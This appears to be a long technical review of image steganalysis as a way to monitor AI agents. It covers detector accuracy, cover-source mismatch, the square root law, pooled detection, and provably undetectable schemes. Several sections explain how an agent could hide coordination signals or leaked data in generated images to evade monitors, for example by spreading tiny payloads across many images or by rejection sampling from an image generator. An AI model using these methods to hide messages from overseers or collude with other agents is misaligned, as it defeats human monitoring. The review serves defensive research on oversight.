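The detectors in SADBench took 0.2 to 0.5 hours to train on a single H100, a processor for AI work. Most then took 1.3 to 1.5 milliseconds to check an image, so one H100 could check 100,000 images in about two and a half minutes. Hiding payloads usually took longer. DeepMIH took 153 hours to train and 59 milliseconds per image, and CRoSS, which creates its stego images with a pretrained generator, took almost 24 seconds per image.

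Sun and colleagues see this as a large advantage for the defender. The advantage is smaller if the sender can download a method that is already trained. Mallet and Bas found public weights, the numbers that define a trained network, for four of the five hiding methods they tested. Some text-hiding methods are also quick to train. CLPSTNet, the most reliable one in SADBench, took 0.7 hours. Detection is still fast enough for a monitor to check every image and retrain often.

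### Large payloads and balanced tests

SADBench's near-perfect scores come from very large payloads. Hiding a colour picture inside another of the same size takes 24 bits per pixel, as much data as the cover image itself. In a separate test of payload size, Sun and colleagues reduced the hidden picture to an eighth of the cover's width and height. The smaller picture still takes 0.375 bits per pixel, or about 98,000 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

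Content-adaptive methods with a similar payload per pixel are much harder to detect. Planolles and colleagues used S-UNIWARD to embed 0.4 bits per pixel in greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, or about 26,000 bits per image. They trained each network on 12,000 pairs of cover and stego images from the same source, so conditions were close to ideal for the detector. A network called SID was right 69% of the time, Yedroudj-Net 77%, and a version of Yedroudj-Net with more widely spaced filters 78%. These payloads are more than two thousand times larger than a ten-bit signal, so SADBench's 0.997 is almost no guide to the chance of detecting a signal that small.

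SADBench's test set is also too small to confirm a very low false-alarm rate. It contains 1,440 photographs, a fifth of the 7,200 from ALASKA2. Even if a detector wrongly flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.2%, or 200 false alarms in 100,000 clean images. Confirming a rate of one in 100,000 would require a far larger collection of clean images, which is easy to gather because no stego images are needed.

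### Failures on unfamiliar images and methods

Sun and colleagues also tested detectors on images unlike those they were trained on. Some tests used the same hiding method on a different collection of photographs, and others used a different hiding method.

| Detector | Training images | Test images | F1-score, matched | F1-score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegNet | DS, ALASKA2 | DS, DIV2K | 0.99 | 0.03 |
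| StegNet | HiNet, DIV2K | HiNet, ALASKA2 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| SiaStegNet | CLPSTNet, DIV2K | CLPSTNet, ALASKA2 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| StegNet | RoSteALS, DIV2K | RoSteALS, ALASKA2 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| StegNet | StegFormer | DeepMIH | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| SiaStegNet | HiDDeN | CLPSTNet | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| SiaStegNet | HiDDeN | FNNS | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| XuNet | CRoSS | HiNet | 1.00 | 0.88 |

On a balanced set, an F1-score of 0.03 means that the detector flagged at most about 3% of the stego images. Missing so many is dangerous because a monitor who receives no alarms may conclude that the images are clean.

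Some combinations transferred well. Most of the neural networks still detected PRIS and CRoSS almost perfectly after a change of collection, probably because those two methods alter images heavily. Training XuNet on CRoSS also helped it detect HiNet and PRIS. But detectors trained on hidden pictures were poor at finding hidden text, and vice versa. Each detector's average F1-score for such transfers was between 0.10 and 0.30.

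An F1-score depends on the threshold, so a detector with an F1-score near zero might still rate stego images slightly higher than cover images. In that case, a lower threshold would recover some of its accuracy. Planolles and colleagues tried lowering the threshold for networks trained on images of a different size, but it did not help.

Each detector in these transfer tests was trained on only one hiding method. A real monitor would train on all twelve and any others available, or run several detectors side by side. Sun and colleagues accept that this would widen coverage, but note that a combination of detectors still needs representative training images and can still miss a new method. The scores near zero are therefore too pessimistic for publicly known methods, but more realistic for cases where an agent writes its own embedding code or uses a method the monitor wasn't trained on.

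### Cover-source mismatch

Detectors lose accuracy on images from an unfamiliar source, a problem researchers call cover-source mismatch. The source includes the camera, its settings and every later processing step, such as sharpening, resizing and compression. Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024), in *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*, explain why the problem affects steganalysis more than object recognition. A cat stays visible whatever the camera, but embedding usually changes an image's statistics much less than a change of source does. A detector can therefore mistake clean images from a new source for stego images, or stego images for clean ones.

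Giboulot and colleagues measured the effect with EfficientNet. They took raw photographs from an iPad and developed them, turning the sensor's readings into finished pictures, in several ways. A detector trained on pictures from a simple developing algorithm had an error rate of 0.3% on pictures of the same kind, but 42.6% on the same scenes developed with a more advanced algorithm. A detector trained on pictures from the more advanced algorithm had an error rate of 10.2% on them. The camera, its settings and the payload were identical. In the worst cases across all the cameras, changing only the processing raised the error rate by almost 50 percentage points, so the detector did no better than guessing.

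Switching cameras raised error rates less, but the increase could still be large. The detector trained on images from a high-quality Nikon had the lowest error rate on its own camera's images, 1.6%, but was the worst choice for images from other cameras, where it added 16 to 28 percentage points to the error rate. A very low error rate in a matched test can just mean that the images were easy, so it is a poor reason to choose a detector for use elsewhere.

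The scene also affects a detector's error rate. When Giboulot and colleagues trained on smooth pictures and tested on textured ones with the same processing, the error rate rose by about 12 percentage points. Training on textured pictures and testing on smooth ones raised it by 1 to 6 points.

In their review of 102 papers, Mallet and colleagues found that JPEG compression had the largest effect and that later processing steps generally mattered more than earlier ones. This makes it harder to monitor AI agents, because each processing step changes the source that the detector has to deal with. One tool may shrink a screenshot, a second may save it as a JPEG and a third may compress it again, all for innocent reasons.

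Even a difference in size between training and test images can change a detector's error rates. Planolles and colleagues cropped the same photographs to several sizes and adjusted the payloads so that each size was equally hard for a detector trained on that size. A network trained on 512 by 512 pixels flagged 29% of clean images at 256 by 256, but only 16% at 1,024 by 1,024. It missed 19% of the images with payloads at the smaller size and 31% at the larger. Overall accuracy was about the same at both sizes, so it would not have revealed the problem.

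### Attempts to reduce the mismatch

The simplest remedy is to train on more varied images. Giboulot and colleagues trained a detector on equal shares of photographs developed in different ways, without increasing the total number of images. Its error rate was at most 6 percentage points higher than that of a detector trained on images matching the test set, while training on a badly chosen single source could add 30 points or more. Mallet and colleagues found that mixed training performed best overall in the studies they reviewed.

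In Giboulot and colleagues' experiment, however, the mixture included every kind of processing found in the test images. Abecidan and colleagues tried a harder case, using photographs by three Flickr users whose editing habits they did not know. They embedded a large payload in the photographs and compared several ways of choosing 1,000 pairs of training images. The first row of the table gives the error rate with training images from the right source, and the other rows give the percentage points that each method added to that rate.

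| Training images | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same source | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Other photographs with the same JPEG settings | +37 | +30 | +45 |
| A mixture of eight sources | +14 | +7 | +36 |
| The most similar of the eight sources, chosen for each image | +27 | 0 | +35 |
| Photographs adapted to resemble the target images | +8 | +7 | +26 |

The last row shows Abecidan and colleagues' own method, which needs 500 images from the target source but no labels showing which are stego images. A program learns a small filter that gives other photographs the same noise pattern as the target images. The monitor then applies the filter to a collection of clean images, embeds payloads in half of the filtered copies and trains a detector on the result. The figures in the table come from target sets in which half the images carried a payload, but the method did about as well when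 all or none of them did.

This is a clear improvement on Sony's images, but an error rate of 27% on Canon's is still far too high for routine monitoring. The test also assumed the monitor knew the hiding method and the payload size. The learned filter cannot imitate resizing, which is common when agents handle images, and the method assumes that all target images have gone through the same processing. The detector was a simple classifier on hand-built features, so a neural network might give different results.

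A one-class detector learns only from cover images and flags whatever looks unusual. It needs no stego examples, which makes it attractive when the hiding method is unknown. But if a change of source alters an image's statistics more than embedding does, a clean image from a new source will often look more unusual than a stego image from a familiar one. One-class training therefore does not remove the mismatch, and every software update could cause many false alarms.

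A monitor can also try to recognise when a detector is likely to be unreliable. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) suggests that the ultimate solution may be to detect the mismatch and then raise an alarm or refuse to decide. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) presents a method for doing this with a set of images from one suspicious source. Refusing to decide prevents false confidence, but someone still has to check those images another way.

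### Generated pictures, charts and screenshots

Almost all of these experiments used camera photographs as cover images, but agents often send generated images, which have different noise and texture. *Are Deepfakes a Game Changer in Digital Images Steganography Leveraging the Cover-Source-Mismatch?* examines whether a sender could exploit this difference by choosing generated images as covers.

Pristauz-Telsnigg's master's thesis at St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences, *How synthetic images effects modern steganalysis*, tested detectors trained on real photographs against AI-generated images. The detectors came from Aletheia, an open-source steganalysis toolkit. The test images came from modern diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and carried payloads embedded with J-UNIWARD or a similar method, J-MiPOD. The detectors' total error rate was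 often close to 50%. After further training on generated images, they did significantly better, even on pictures from generators outside the training set. Detection was also easier when the JPEG quality was lower.

These results suggest that when the sender modifies a finished picture, generated covers are mainly a training-data problem. Mallet and colleagues observe that the mismatch disappears if the steganalyst knows the source and trains on it. The operator of an agent system is often well placed to do this, because an operator who knows which generator, charting software and compression settings the agents use can produce as many clean images as training requires. When one of these components changes, retraining a detector like those in SADBench takes about half an hour. Pictures from the web, users or another company's agents remain difficult because the operator does not control how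 they were made.

Detection is harder when the sender hides the payload while the picture is being generated. *Rethinking Security of Diffusion-based Generative Steganography* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes hiding methods based on diffusion models as effective against traditional steganalysis. In SADBench, the diffusion-based method CRoSS was among the easiest to detect, and the best networks reached F1-scores of 1.000. But CRoSS changed the colour values by about 17 steps on average, and the clean test images were photographs. A network could therefore have succeeded by recognising that a picture was generated, without detecting the payload. That clue would not help in an agent system where most innocent pictures are generated too.

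A monitor can also examine images in the generator's latent space, the compact internal representation that the generator turns into pixels. *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (2025) does this for a specific hiding method and combines evidence from several images. The monitor would normally need a copy of the generator to convert pictures back into that representation. An operator who runs the generator has a copy, but a monitor who receives pictures from outside may not know which generator produced them.

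None of these experiments tested screenshots or charts. Giboulot and colleagues found that detectors trained and tested on the same kind of image did much better on smooth pictures than on textured ones. With one type of processing, the error rates were 7.0% and 29.3% respectively. A detector trained on charts, which have large flat areas, might therefore do very well on them, though one trained on photographs could easily fail. Screenshots are harder because a single image may contain several sources, combining flat backgrounds and sharp text with a photograph that another program has already compressed.

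## How much can be hidden before detection becomes certain

The rich model has an error rate of about 40% at small payloads, but someone may build a detector that finds them more reliably. Information theory gives limits that apply to every possible detector.

### A limit on every detector

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the monitor's task as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the image comes from the distribution of cover images, *P*, or it comes from the distribution of stego images, *Q*. Each distribution assigns a probability to every possible image. Cachin measures the security of a hiding method by the KL divergence between the two:

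*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

The sum runs over every possible image *x*, and ln is the natural logarithm. *D* is zero when the two distributions are identical, which is perfect security, and it grows as they differ more.

A detector reduces each image to one of two answers, flag or pass. This can lose information about where the image came from, but it cannot add any. The detector's answers on cover and stego images therefore cannot be further apart, in KL divergence, than the images themselves. If α is the false-alarm rate and β the missed-detection rate, then for every detector

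α ln [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) ln [(1 − α) / β] ≤ *D*(*P*‖*Q*).

The left side is the KL divergence between the distributions of the detector's answers on cover images, which it flags with probability α, and on stego images, which it flags with probability 1 − β. For a detector that never raises a false alarm (α = 0), the inequality becomes β ≥ e^(−*D*). If *D* is 0.02, such a detector misses at least 98% of stego images.

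El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021) use a related bound that is simpler to apply in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*: α + β ≥ 1 − √(*D*/2). With *D* = 0.02, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9, so they average at least 45%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These inequalities limit what a monitor can achieve, but a large *D* does not guarantee that an existing detector will find the payload. Nobody can calculate *D* exactly for real photographs, because their distribution is unknown. Theorists therefore start with artificial images whose distribution they choose.

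### The square root law

According to the square root law, the payload that a sender can hide safely grows only with the square root of the space available. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) proves a simple version for an image with *n* independent pixels, each either 0 or 1. An ordinary pixel is 1 with probability *p*. The payload uses about *m* pixels, scattered at random, and because the hiding method is imperfect, these are 1 with a different probability, *q*. As *n* grows, some detector approaches perfect accuracy if *m* grows faster than √*n*, but every detector approaches random guessing if *m* grows more slowly than √*n*.

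For example, when *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6, a clean image of 1,000,000 pixels has 500,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 500. A payload that uses 1,000 pixels adds 100 ones on average, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. A payload that uses 10,000 pixels shifts the average by 2 standard deviations. The table gives the results for a monitor who only counts ones.

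| Pixels used | Shift in standard deviations | Average of the two error rates at the best threshold | Stego images flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 46% | 1.7% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 31% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 16% | 37% |
| 20,000 | 4 | 2% | 95% |

Ker's proof has two parts. The first shows that counting ones detects payloads that grow faster than √*n*. Suppose *q* is greater than *p*, and the monitor flags an image when the number of ones exceeds *np* by more than *t*√*n*. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent terms strays from its average, shows that the false-alarm rate is below e^(−2*t*²) at every image size, or about 0.03% for *t* = 2. The payload raises the expected count by *m*(*q* − *p*). If *m* grows faster than √*n*, this rise eventually exceeds *t*√*n* by any multiple of √*n*, and the missed-detection rate falls to zero. The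 monitor can also raise *t* slowly as *n* grows, which brings the false-alarm rate to zero too.

The second part uses Cachin's inequality. A pixel in a stego image is 1 with probability *p* + (*m*/*n*)(*q* − *p*), which is barely different from *p*. For such a small change, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change, and the divergences of independent pixels add up. The total is approximately

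*D* ≈ *m*²(*q* − *p*)² / [2*np*(1 − *p*)].

If *m* grows more slowly than √*n*, then *m*²/*n* and *D* both shrink to zero, and no detector can do noticeably better than guessing. In the example, with 1,000 used pixels, *D* is 0.02, so any detector has an average error of at least 45%. Counting ones has an average error of 46%, so a better method could reduce it by at most about one percentage point.

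If the image has four times as many pixels, the standard deviation of the count only doubles, to 1,000. The sender can then use 2,000 pixels, twice as many as before, at the same risk. But a sender who uses a fixed share of the pixels becomes easier to catch as images get larger. Ker's talk cites work by Moulin and colleagues in which the missed-detection rate then falls exponentially. Ker therefore warns against judging payloads by bits per pixel. A payload of 0.1 bits per pixel can be much riskier in a large screenshot than in a thumbnail.

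### Dependent pixels, keys and the missing constant

Neighbouring pixels in real images depend on one another. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved the law for images modelled as a Markov chain, in which each pixel depends on the one before it. Their proof still requires the embedding changes to be independent. A later proof, noted by Vlasov (2019) in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, covers Markov random fields, a more realistic model of photographs in which a pixel can depend on neighbours on every side.

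How much data an image can safely hide also depends on how correlated its pixels are. El-Arsh and colleagues find that the limit is highest when all parts of an image vary independently, as in a noisy, highly textured picture, and lowest when they are fully correlated, as in a clear sky. A chart with a plain background may therefore have millions of pixels but little safe capacity.

The law limits the number of changes, but a change can carry more than one bit. A sender who changes 1,000 of a million pixels can encode about 11,400 bits in the choice of which pixels to change. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) puts the safe payload at the order of √*n* log *n* bits when the image reaches the receiver without noise. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, this is only slightly faster growth than √*n*.

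The proof assumes that the monitor does not know which pixels carry the payload. The sender and receiver need a shared key to agree on those pixels, and if the key is short, the monitor can try every possible key. A 20-bit key, for example, has about a million possible values, each selecting its own 1,000 pixels. A wrong key selects about 500 ones, with a standard deviation of about 16, while the right key selects about 600. Even in a million attempts, chance would almost never produce a count that high, so the monitor finds the payload even though the total count looks normal.

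Ker proved in 2009 that the square root law holds in this model only if the key grows at least in proportion to the payload. In 2010, he argued that the law does not need such a long key. The 2009 theorem also allows the monitor unlimited computing power. No real computer could try every 128-bit key, so an ordinary cryptographic key would probably be enough in practice.

*Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) proved that a sender can covertly transmit on the order of √*n* bits without a shared key when the monitor's view of the transmission is noisier than the receiver's. The proof models a noisy communication channel, not an image, but it suggests that a monitor should inspect the exact file the receiving agent opens rather than a thumbnail or a compressed copy.

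The law gives how fast the safe payload grows, but not how many bits are safe in a particular image. That number also depends on a constant, which varies with the hiding method and the source of the images. Ker relates the constant to Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the distribution of images is to a small payload. Researchers can estimate Fisher information from real images, but this takes a lot of computation.

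El-Arsh and colleagues modelled images with a Gaussian distribution and calculated that an image of *n* pixels can carry a payload of at most 2ε√*n*, where ε is the largest value of 1 − α − β that the sender will accept. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels and an average error of 20%, ε is 0.6 and the limit is below 1,000 bits. Yet the rich model had an error rate of about 20% against S-UNIWARD with a payload of 104,858 bits, over 100 times the limit. El-Arsh and colleagues attribute such gaps to current detectors being far worse than the best possible one. Their Gaussian model may also describe real photographs poorly, so the comparison does not prove that much better detectors can be built.

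### Tests on real images

*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested the law on real images, using three hiding methods and four detectors. Some methods changed pixels and others changed JPEG coefficients. The results followed the law closely.

Vlasov repeated the test on JPEG images with a newer hiding method, J-UNIWARD, and a detector that computed 22,510 features from each image. The images came from two collections, one of 9,539 photographs that a single Flickr user took with one camera and one of 10,000 photographs from BOSSbase. Vlasov cropped the Flickr photographs to ten sizes and the BOSSbase photographs to eight, so that the same scenes appeared at every size.

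With a payload of 36,223 bits in Flickr images of 1,056 by 792 pixels, the average error rate was 22.5%. Vlasov then varied the payload with image size in four ways:

| How the payload changed with image size | What happened to detection in larger images |
|---|---|
| It stayed the same | Accuracy fell towards guessing |
| It grew with √*n* | Accuracy stayed roughly constant |
| It grew with √*n* log *n* | Accuracy stayed slightly closer to constant |
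| It grew in proportion to *n* | Accuracy rose |

Under the square root rule, the payload in the largest Flickr images, 3,072 by 2,304 pixels, was about 105,000 bits. This was nearly three times the payload in the 1,056 by 792 pixel images, but only about a third as many bits per pixel. The smallest Flickr images did not fit the pattern, and Vlasov treated them as an outlier. Vlasov ran the classifier only once for each combination of size and payload, so the small advantage of the logarithmic rule is less certain than the broad trend.

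Planolles and colleagues found that neural networks behave differently, although Vlasov saw no reason to expect this. They first scaled payloads by the square root law with its logarithmic factor. SID's accuracy fell from 69% on images of 256 by 256 pixels to 62% at 512 by 512, so the law had reduced the payload per pixel too much to keep accuracy steady. They then searched for the payloads that kept Yedroudj-Net's accuracy at 76% to 77%. The first and last payload columns in the table show what the two simple rules would predict from the smallest image size.

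| Image size | √*n* log *n* rule | Payload at equal accuracy | Payload proportional to *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 26,214 bits | 26,214 bits | 26,214 bits |
| 512 × 512 | 58,982 bits | 83,991 bits | 104,858 bits |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 131,072 bits | 302,986 bits | 419,430 bits |

The measured payloads grew more slowly than the number of pixels, but much faster than the law predicts. Planolles and colleagues conclude that their images did not meet the law's assumptions, which include independence and very large covers. Another possible explanation is that the networks made poor use of the extra pixels. In that case, a better detector would eliminate the sender's extra capacity.

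In *The square root law of steganography*, Ker (2017) distinguishes between the law as a rule of thumb and as a theorem. The tests support the rule of thumb that larger images can hide more data in total, but usually less per pixel. A monitor cannot use these tests to determine how many hidden bits are safe or unsafe.

### Many images from one sender

The same arithmetic applies when a sender spreads a payload over many images. In the example, using 1,000 pixels shifts the count in one image by 0.2 standard deviations. Over 100 such images, the total shift is 100 times as large but the random variation is only ten times as large, so the combined shift is 2 standard deviations. Each image on its own still looks clean.

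*Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Ker, 2006) named the two sides of this problem. In batch steganography, a sender divides a payload among many images. In pooled steganalysis, a monitor combines weak evidence from many images into one decision about their sender. An agent that sends images all day gives the monitor a large sample, but the number of images needed depends heavily on the payload in each. The table shows how many images are needed for the combined shift to reach 4 standard deviations, which is enough to reduce the rates of false alarms and missed detections to about 2% each.

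| Pixels used per image | Shift per image | Images needed | Time at 1,000 images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 400 | about 10 hours |
| 100 | 0.02 | 40,000 | 40 days |
| 10 | 0.002 | 4,000,000 | 11 years |

An agent that constantly leaks data through images is likely to be detected, but one that sends only a few bits per image to coordinate with other agents can go undetected for years. An agent that sends a single ten-bit signal and then stops is even harder to detect, because the clean images it sends afterward dilute the evidence.

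A sender can stay hidden for longer by gradually reducing the payload. For the total to grow with the square root of the number of images, a sender who uses 1,000 pixels in the first image can use only about 50 in the hundredth and 5 in the ten-thousandth. Vlasov describes this as the secret channel drying out. Even then, the total grows slightly too fast, because a monitor who gives more weight to the early images will slowly gain evidence. Ker's 2006 analysis assumed that both sides knew the number of images in advance and left continuing streams, which are more relevant to AI agents, for later work.

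Pooling only works if the monitor saves each image's score. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, observe that a typical detector checks emailed images one at a time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, such a detector flags on average 1.7 of the 100 stego images in the example, compared with 1 in 100 clean images, a difference too small to support a conclusion. Adding up the saved scores, however, gives the shift of 2 standard deviations.

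The simplest way to combine scores is to average them. Another is to count how many exceed the median for clean images. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations in the scores raises the expected count from 50 to about 58 in 100 images. That increase is 1.6 standard deviations of the count, which is slightly weaker evidence than the average gives. A sender can also exploit counting by putting the whole payload into one image, which changes the count by at most one, however large the payload is.

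Ker found that the best way to spread a payload across images depends on how the monitor combines their scores. If the monitor counts suspicious images, the sender should fill as few as possible. If the monitor averages the scores, how the payload is spread makes no difference. If the monitor uses a likelihood-ratio test to distinguish a clean batch from a mixed one, the sender should spread very small payloads thinly and concentrate larger ones. But a monitor who looks for unusually high scores will easily find a completely full image. In a 2010 talk, Ker describes this as a game in which neither side has a single best strategy. *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG* (2019) proposes learning the combining rule from data when the monitor does not know how the sender spreads the payload.

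Ker tested pooling with LSB replacement and sample-pairs analysis on 14,000 greyscale images of 640 by 416 pixels, in batches of up to 4,000. Detection was poor with 10 images when payloads averaged 1% of capacity, with 100 images at 0.3%, and with 1,000 images at 0.1%. In each case, it improved rapidly as batches grew beyond that size. So a payload one-tenth as large needed about 100 times as many images, as the square root law predicts.

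The experiments also exposed a serious weakness in pooled detection, which averages out random errors over many images but not systematic ones. On the main collection, sample-pairs analysis overestimated the payload by only 0.018% of capacity on average. On some other kinds of images, such as colour photographs that had never been compressed, the bias was 0.5% or more. A pooled detector can't distinguish a 0.5% bias from a payload of that size in every image, so it will eventually flag every innocent sender of such images.

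More data makes this form of cover-source mismatch worse, because an agent that uses the same charting program all day repeats the program's peculiarities in every chart. Calibrating on clean images of the right type solves the problem, as it does for single-image detectors, but detecting signals of ten pixels per image would require extraordinarily precise calibration.

### Finding one guilty sender in a crowd

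A monitor can avoid some of this calibration by comparing senders with each other. In *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets*, Ker and Pevný (2012) used data from a social network to look for one guilty user among up to 4,000, each with up to 200 images. A conventional detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 8,000 clean images in the largest collection, an average of two per innocent user.

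The method describes each image by 274 numbers that are sensitive to embedding. It measures the distance between each pair of users by comparing their whole sets of images. A user whose images differ systematically from everyone else's will be far from the rest. The method needs no labelled stego images because it uses the other users as the baseline.

An earlier version grouped users into clusters. It worked when 13 cameras stood in for users, but not on real data, where innocent users also differ greatly. Ker and Pevný replaced clustering with the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a user is with how isolated that user's nearest neighbours are. If a user's typical distance to the nearest neighbours is 6, and those neighbours are typically 2 away from their own, the factor is about 3, which is suspicious. If the neighbours were also typically 6 away from their own, the factor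 would be about 1, because the user would be no more isolated than they are.

The result is a ranking of senders, so the monitor can investigate the most suspicious first without having to accuse anyone based on a score. Ker and Pevný could detect a guilty user with a moderate payload even among thousands of others who had sent hundreds of thousands of images. In *Real-world actor-based image steganalysis via classifier inconsistency detection*, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2023) also judge senders instead of single images, but they look for inconsistencies between classifiers.

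Looking for outliers among agents works unusually well for a company that runs many copies of one agent on similar tasks. The copies share the same software, so their innocent images should differ less than those of social-network users, and each copy produces plenty of images in a long day for the monitor to compare. But an innocent agent with an unusual job, such as the only one that handles scanned documents, will also stand out. The method is of little use with only two or three agents, or when most of them collude. Copies of the same model might all hide payloads in the same way, in which case none would be an outlier.

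### Models without a square root limit

Other theoretical models allow payloads that grow in proportion to image size. Che and colleagues therefore advise taking the square root law "with a pinch of salt". They trace the disagreement to different views of what counts as a realistic hiding method.

The models differ mainly over whether the sender can match the distribution of cover images exactly. In Ker's model, a used pixel is 1 with probability *q*, which differs from *p*. If the sender reduces the difference from 0.1 to 0.01, the safe payload becomes ten times as large, but it still grows only with the square root of *n*. If the difference is zero, *D* is zero for any payload, so the sender can use every pixel. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* explains that this is possible in steganography because the sender can rewrite the cover, even when the monitor knows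 the distribution perfectly.

Filler and colleagues accept that the capacity of a perfectly secure system grows in proportion to image size, but they share Fridrich's doubt that anyone will build such a system for camera images. This doubt applies less to generated images, because a sender who controls the generator can sample directly from its distribution.

The square root limit can also disappear when the monitor's detector is weak. Harmsen and Pearlman calculate how much data a sender can get past a fixed detector. In one of their examples, the detector flags a string of bits if more than half of them are ones. Of the 16 possible four-bit strings, 11 pass, so each string can carry about 3.5 bits of hidden data. With longer strings, the sender can use almost the whole capacity. A better detector would detect that the strings no longer looked like ordinary data, but this one only checks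 whether most of the bits are ones.

Uncertainty about clean images has a similar effect. Che and colleagues proved that when the noise levels are uncertain, a sender can in some cases hide a payload proportional to *n*. In the example with black and white pixels, suppose the monitor knows only that the share of ones in clean images is between 49.9% and 50.1%. A payload in 1% of the pixels raises that share by 0.1 percentage points. If the clean share was 50%, the new share of 50.1% is still within the normal range, however many pixels the image has. More images from the same sender don't help either, unless the monitor can learn more precisely what that sender's clean images look like.

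## Proofs that some hidden messages cannot be detected

The square root limit applies to a sender whose images differ slightly from ordinary ones. An agent that controls an image generator can remove this difference by using the payload to select among images the generator would produce anyway. Proofs show that no detector can find the payload in some schemes of this kind, but they rest on assumptions about the images, the key, the channel and the monitor that do not always hold in an agent system.

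### Perfect and computational security

Under perfect security, stego images have exactly the same distribution as cover images, so any detector flags both at the same rate. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches only 1% of stego images. Pooling many images from one sender does not help either, as long as the whole series has the same distribution as an ordinary series.

Computational security is a weaker guarantee. The two distributions may differ, but no detector can exploit the difference with a feasible amount of computation. In symbols, every efficient detector *A* satisfies

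|Pr[*A* flags a stego image] − Pr[*A* flags a cover image]| ≤ ε(*k*),

where *k* is the length of the key in bits. The detector's running time may grow like any fixed power of *k*, while ε(*k*) must eventually shrink faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *k*. A monitor with unlimited computing power could try every key and break such a scheme. The definition only describes what happens as keys get longer, so the security of a particular setting needs a separate calculation.

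*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) introduced definitions of this type. In the later journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford describe the test that a scheme has to pass. The monitor knows the hiding method and the distribution of ordinary messages, chooses the payloads, and lacks only the key. It then receives either stego messages with those payloads or ordinary messages of the same length, and has to tell which. A scheme that passes is also secure against monitors that know less, as most real ones would.

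### Rejection sampling

Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography is possible if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers widely believe they exist. The sender must also be able to sample ordinary messages, but does not need to know how probable each one is. An agent with an image generator can sample images by running the same prompt repeatedly.

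The simplest version hides one bit. The sender and receiver share a key, and a keyed function assigns each image a 0 or a 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. To send a 1, the sender generates an image and computes its bit. If the bit is 1, the sender sends that image. Otherwise, the sender generates a second image and sends it, whatever its bit.

This procedure leaves the distribution of images unchanged. Suppose the generator produces an image *d* with probability *P*(*d*). The keyed bit is right half the time, so the agent sends *d* as its first draw with probability ½*P*(*d*) and as its second draw with probability ½*P*(*d*), which add up to *P*(*d*). This calculation assumes a truly random function, whereas the agent uses a keyed one. But a detector that noticed the difference could also tell the keyed function from a random one, which contradicts the assumption that nobody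 can do so efficiently.

If the generator rarely repeats itself, the image carries the intended bit three times out of four, so the sender repeats the bit in several images and the receiver takes a majority vote. With 21 images, the vote is wrong about 0.6% of the time.

A faster version hides several bits in one image. The keyed function gives each image a *b*-bit value, and the agent keeps generating images until the value equals the payload. This takes about 2^*b* attempts.

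| Bits hidden in one image | Images generated on average | Time at one image per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | about 1 million | 12 days |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |

Hopper and colleagues proved that if a scheme has to work for every kind of cover and draws at most *t* samples, it can hide only about log₂ *t* bits at a time. Their proof uses artificial cover messages, each of which is a point on a secret curve. A sender who has drawn *t* points cannot calculate a new one, and a monitor who draws a few more can work out the curve and recognise any point that is not on it. The sender therefore has to send one of the *t* points, which conveys at most log₂ *t* bits.

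Sending 100 eight-bit characters at ten bits per image would take 80 images, and the agent would have to generate about 82,000 images to find them. That is far too slow for stealing a database, but a ten-bit coordination signal needs only one sent image and about a thousand attempts. The agent does not need access to the generator's internals.

Hopper and colleagues say their proofs hold only if the sampler is perfect, which includes drawing each sample independently. They doubt that a human sender could do this. An image generator that uses fresh random numbers for each image comes much closer.

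### Perfect security as a coupling

A sender who knows the generator's probabilities can hide more data without generating thousands of images. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly which schemes are perfectly secure and which of those carry the most data.

The sender first encrypts the payload so that it looks like random coin tosses. A coupling is a table that gives a probability to every pair of encrypted payload and image. Each row adds up to the probability of its encrypted payload, and each column adds up to the probability of its image under the cover distribution. Suppose a model draws image A half the time and images B and C a quarter of the time each. To send one encrypted bit, the sender sends A for a 0 and picks B or C at random for a 1.

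| | Image A | Image B | Image C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bit 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The bottom row matches the model's ordinary output, so a monitor who sees only the images learns nothing, even though the receiver recovers the bit every time.

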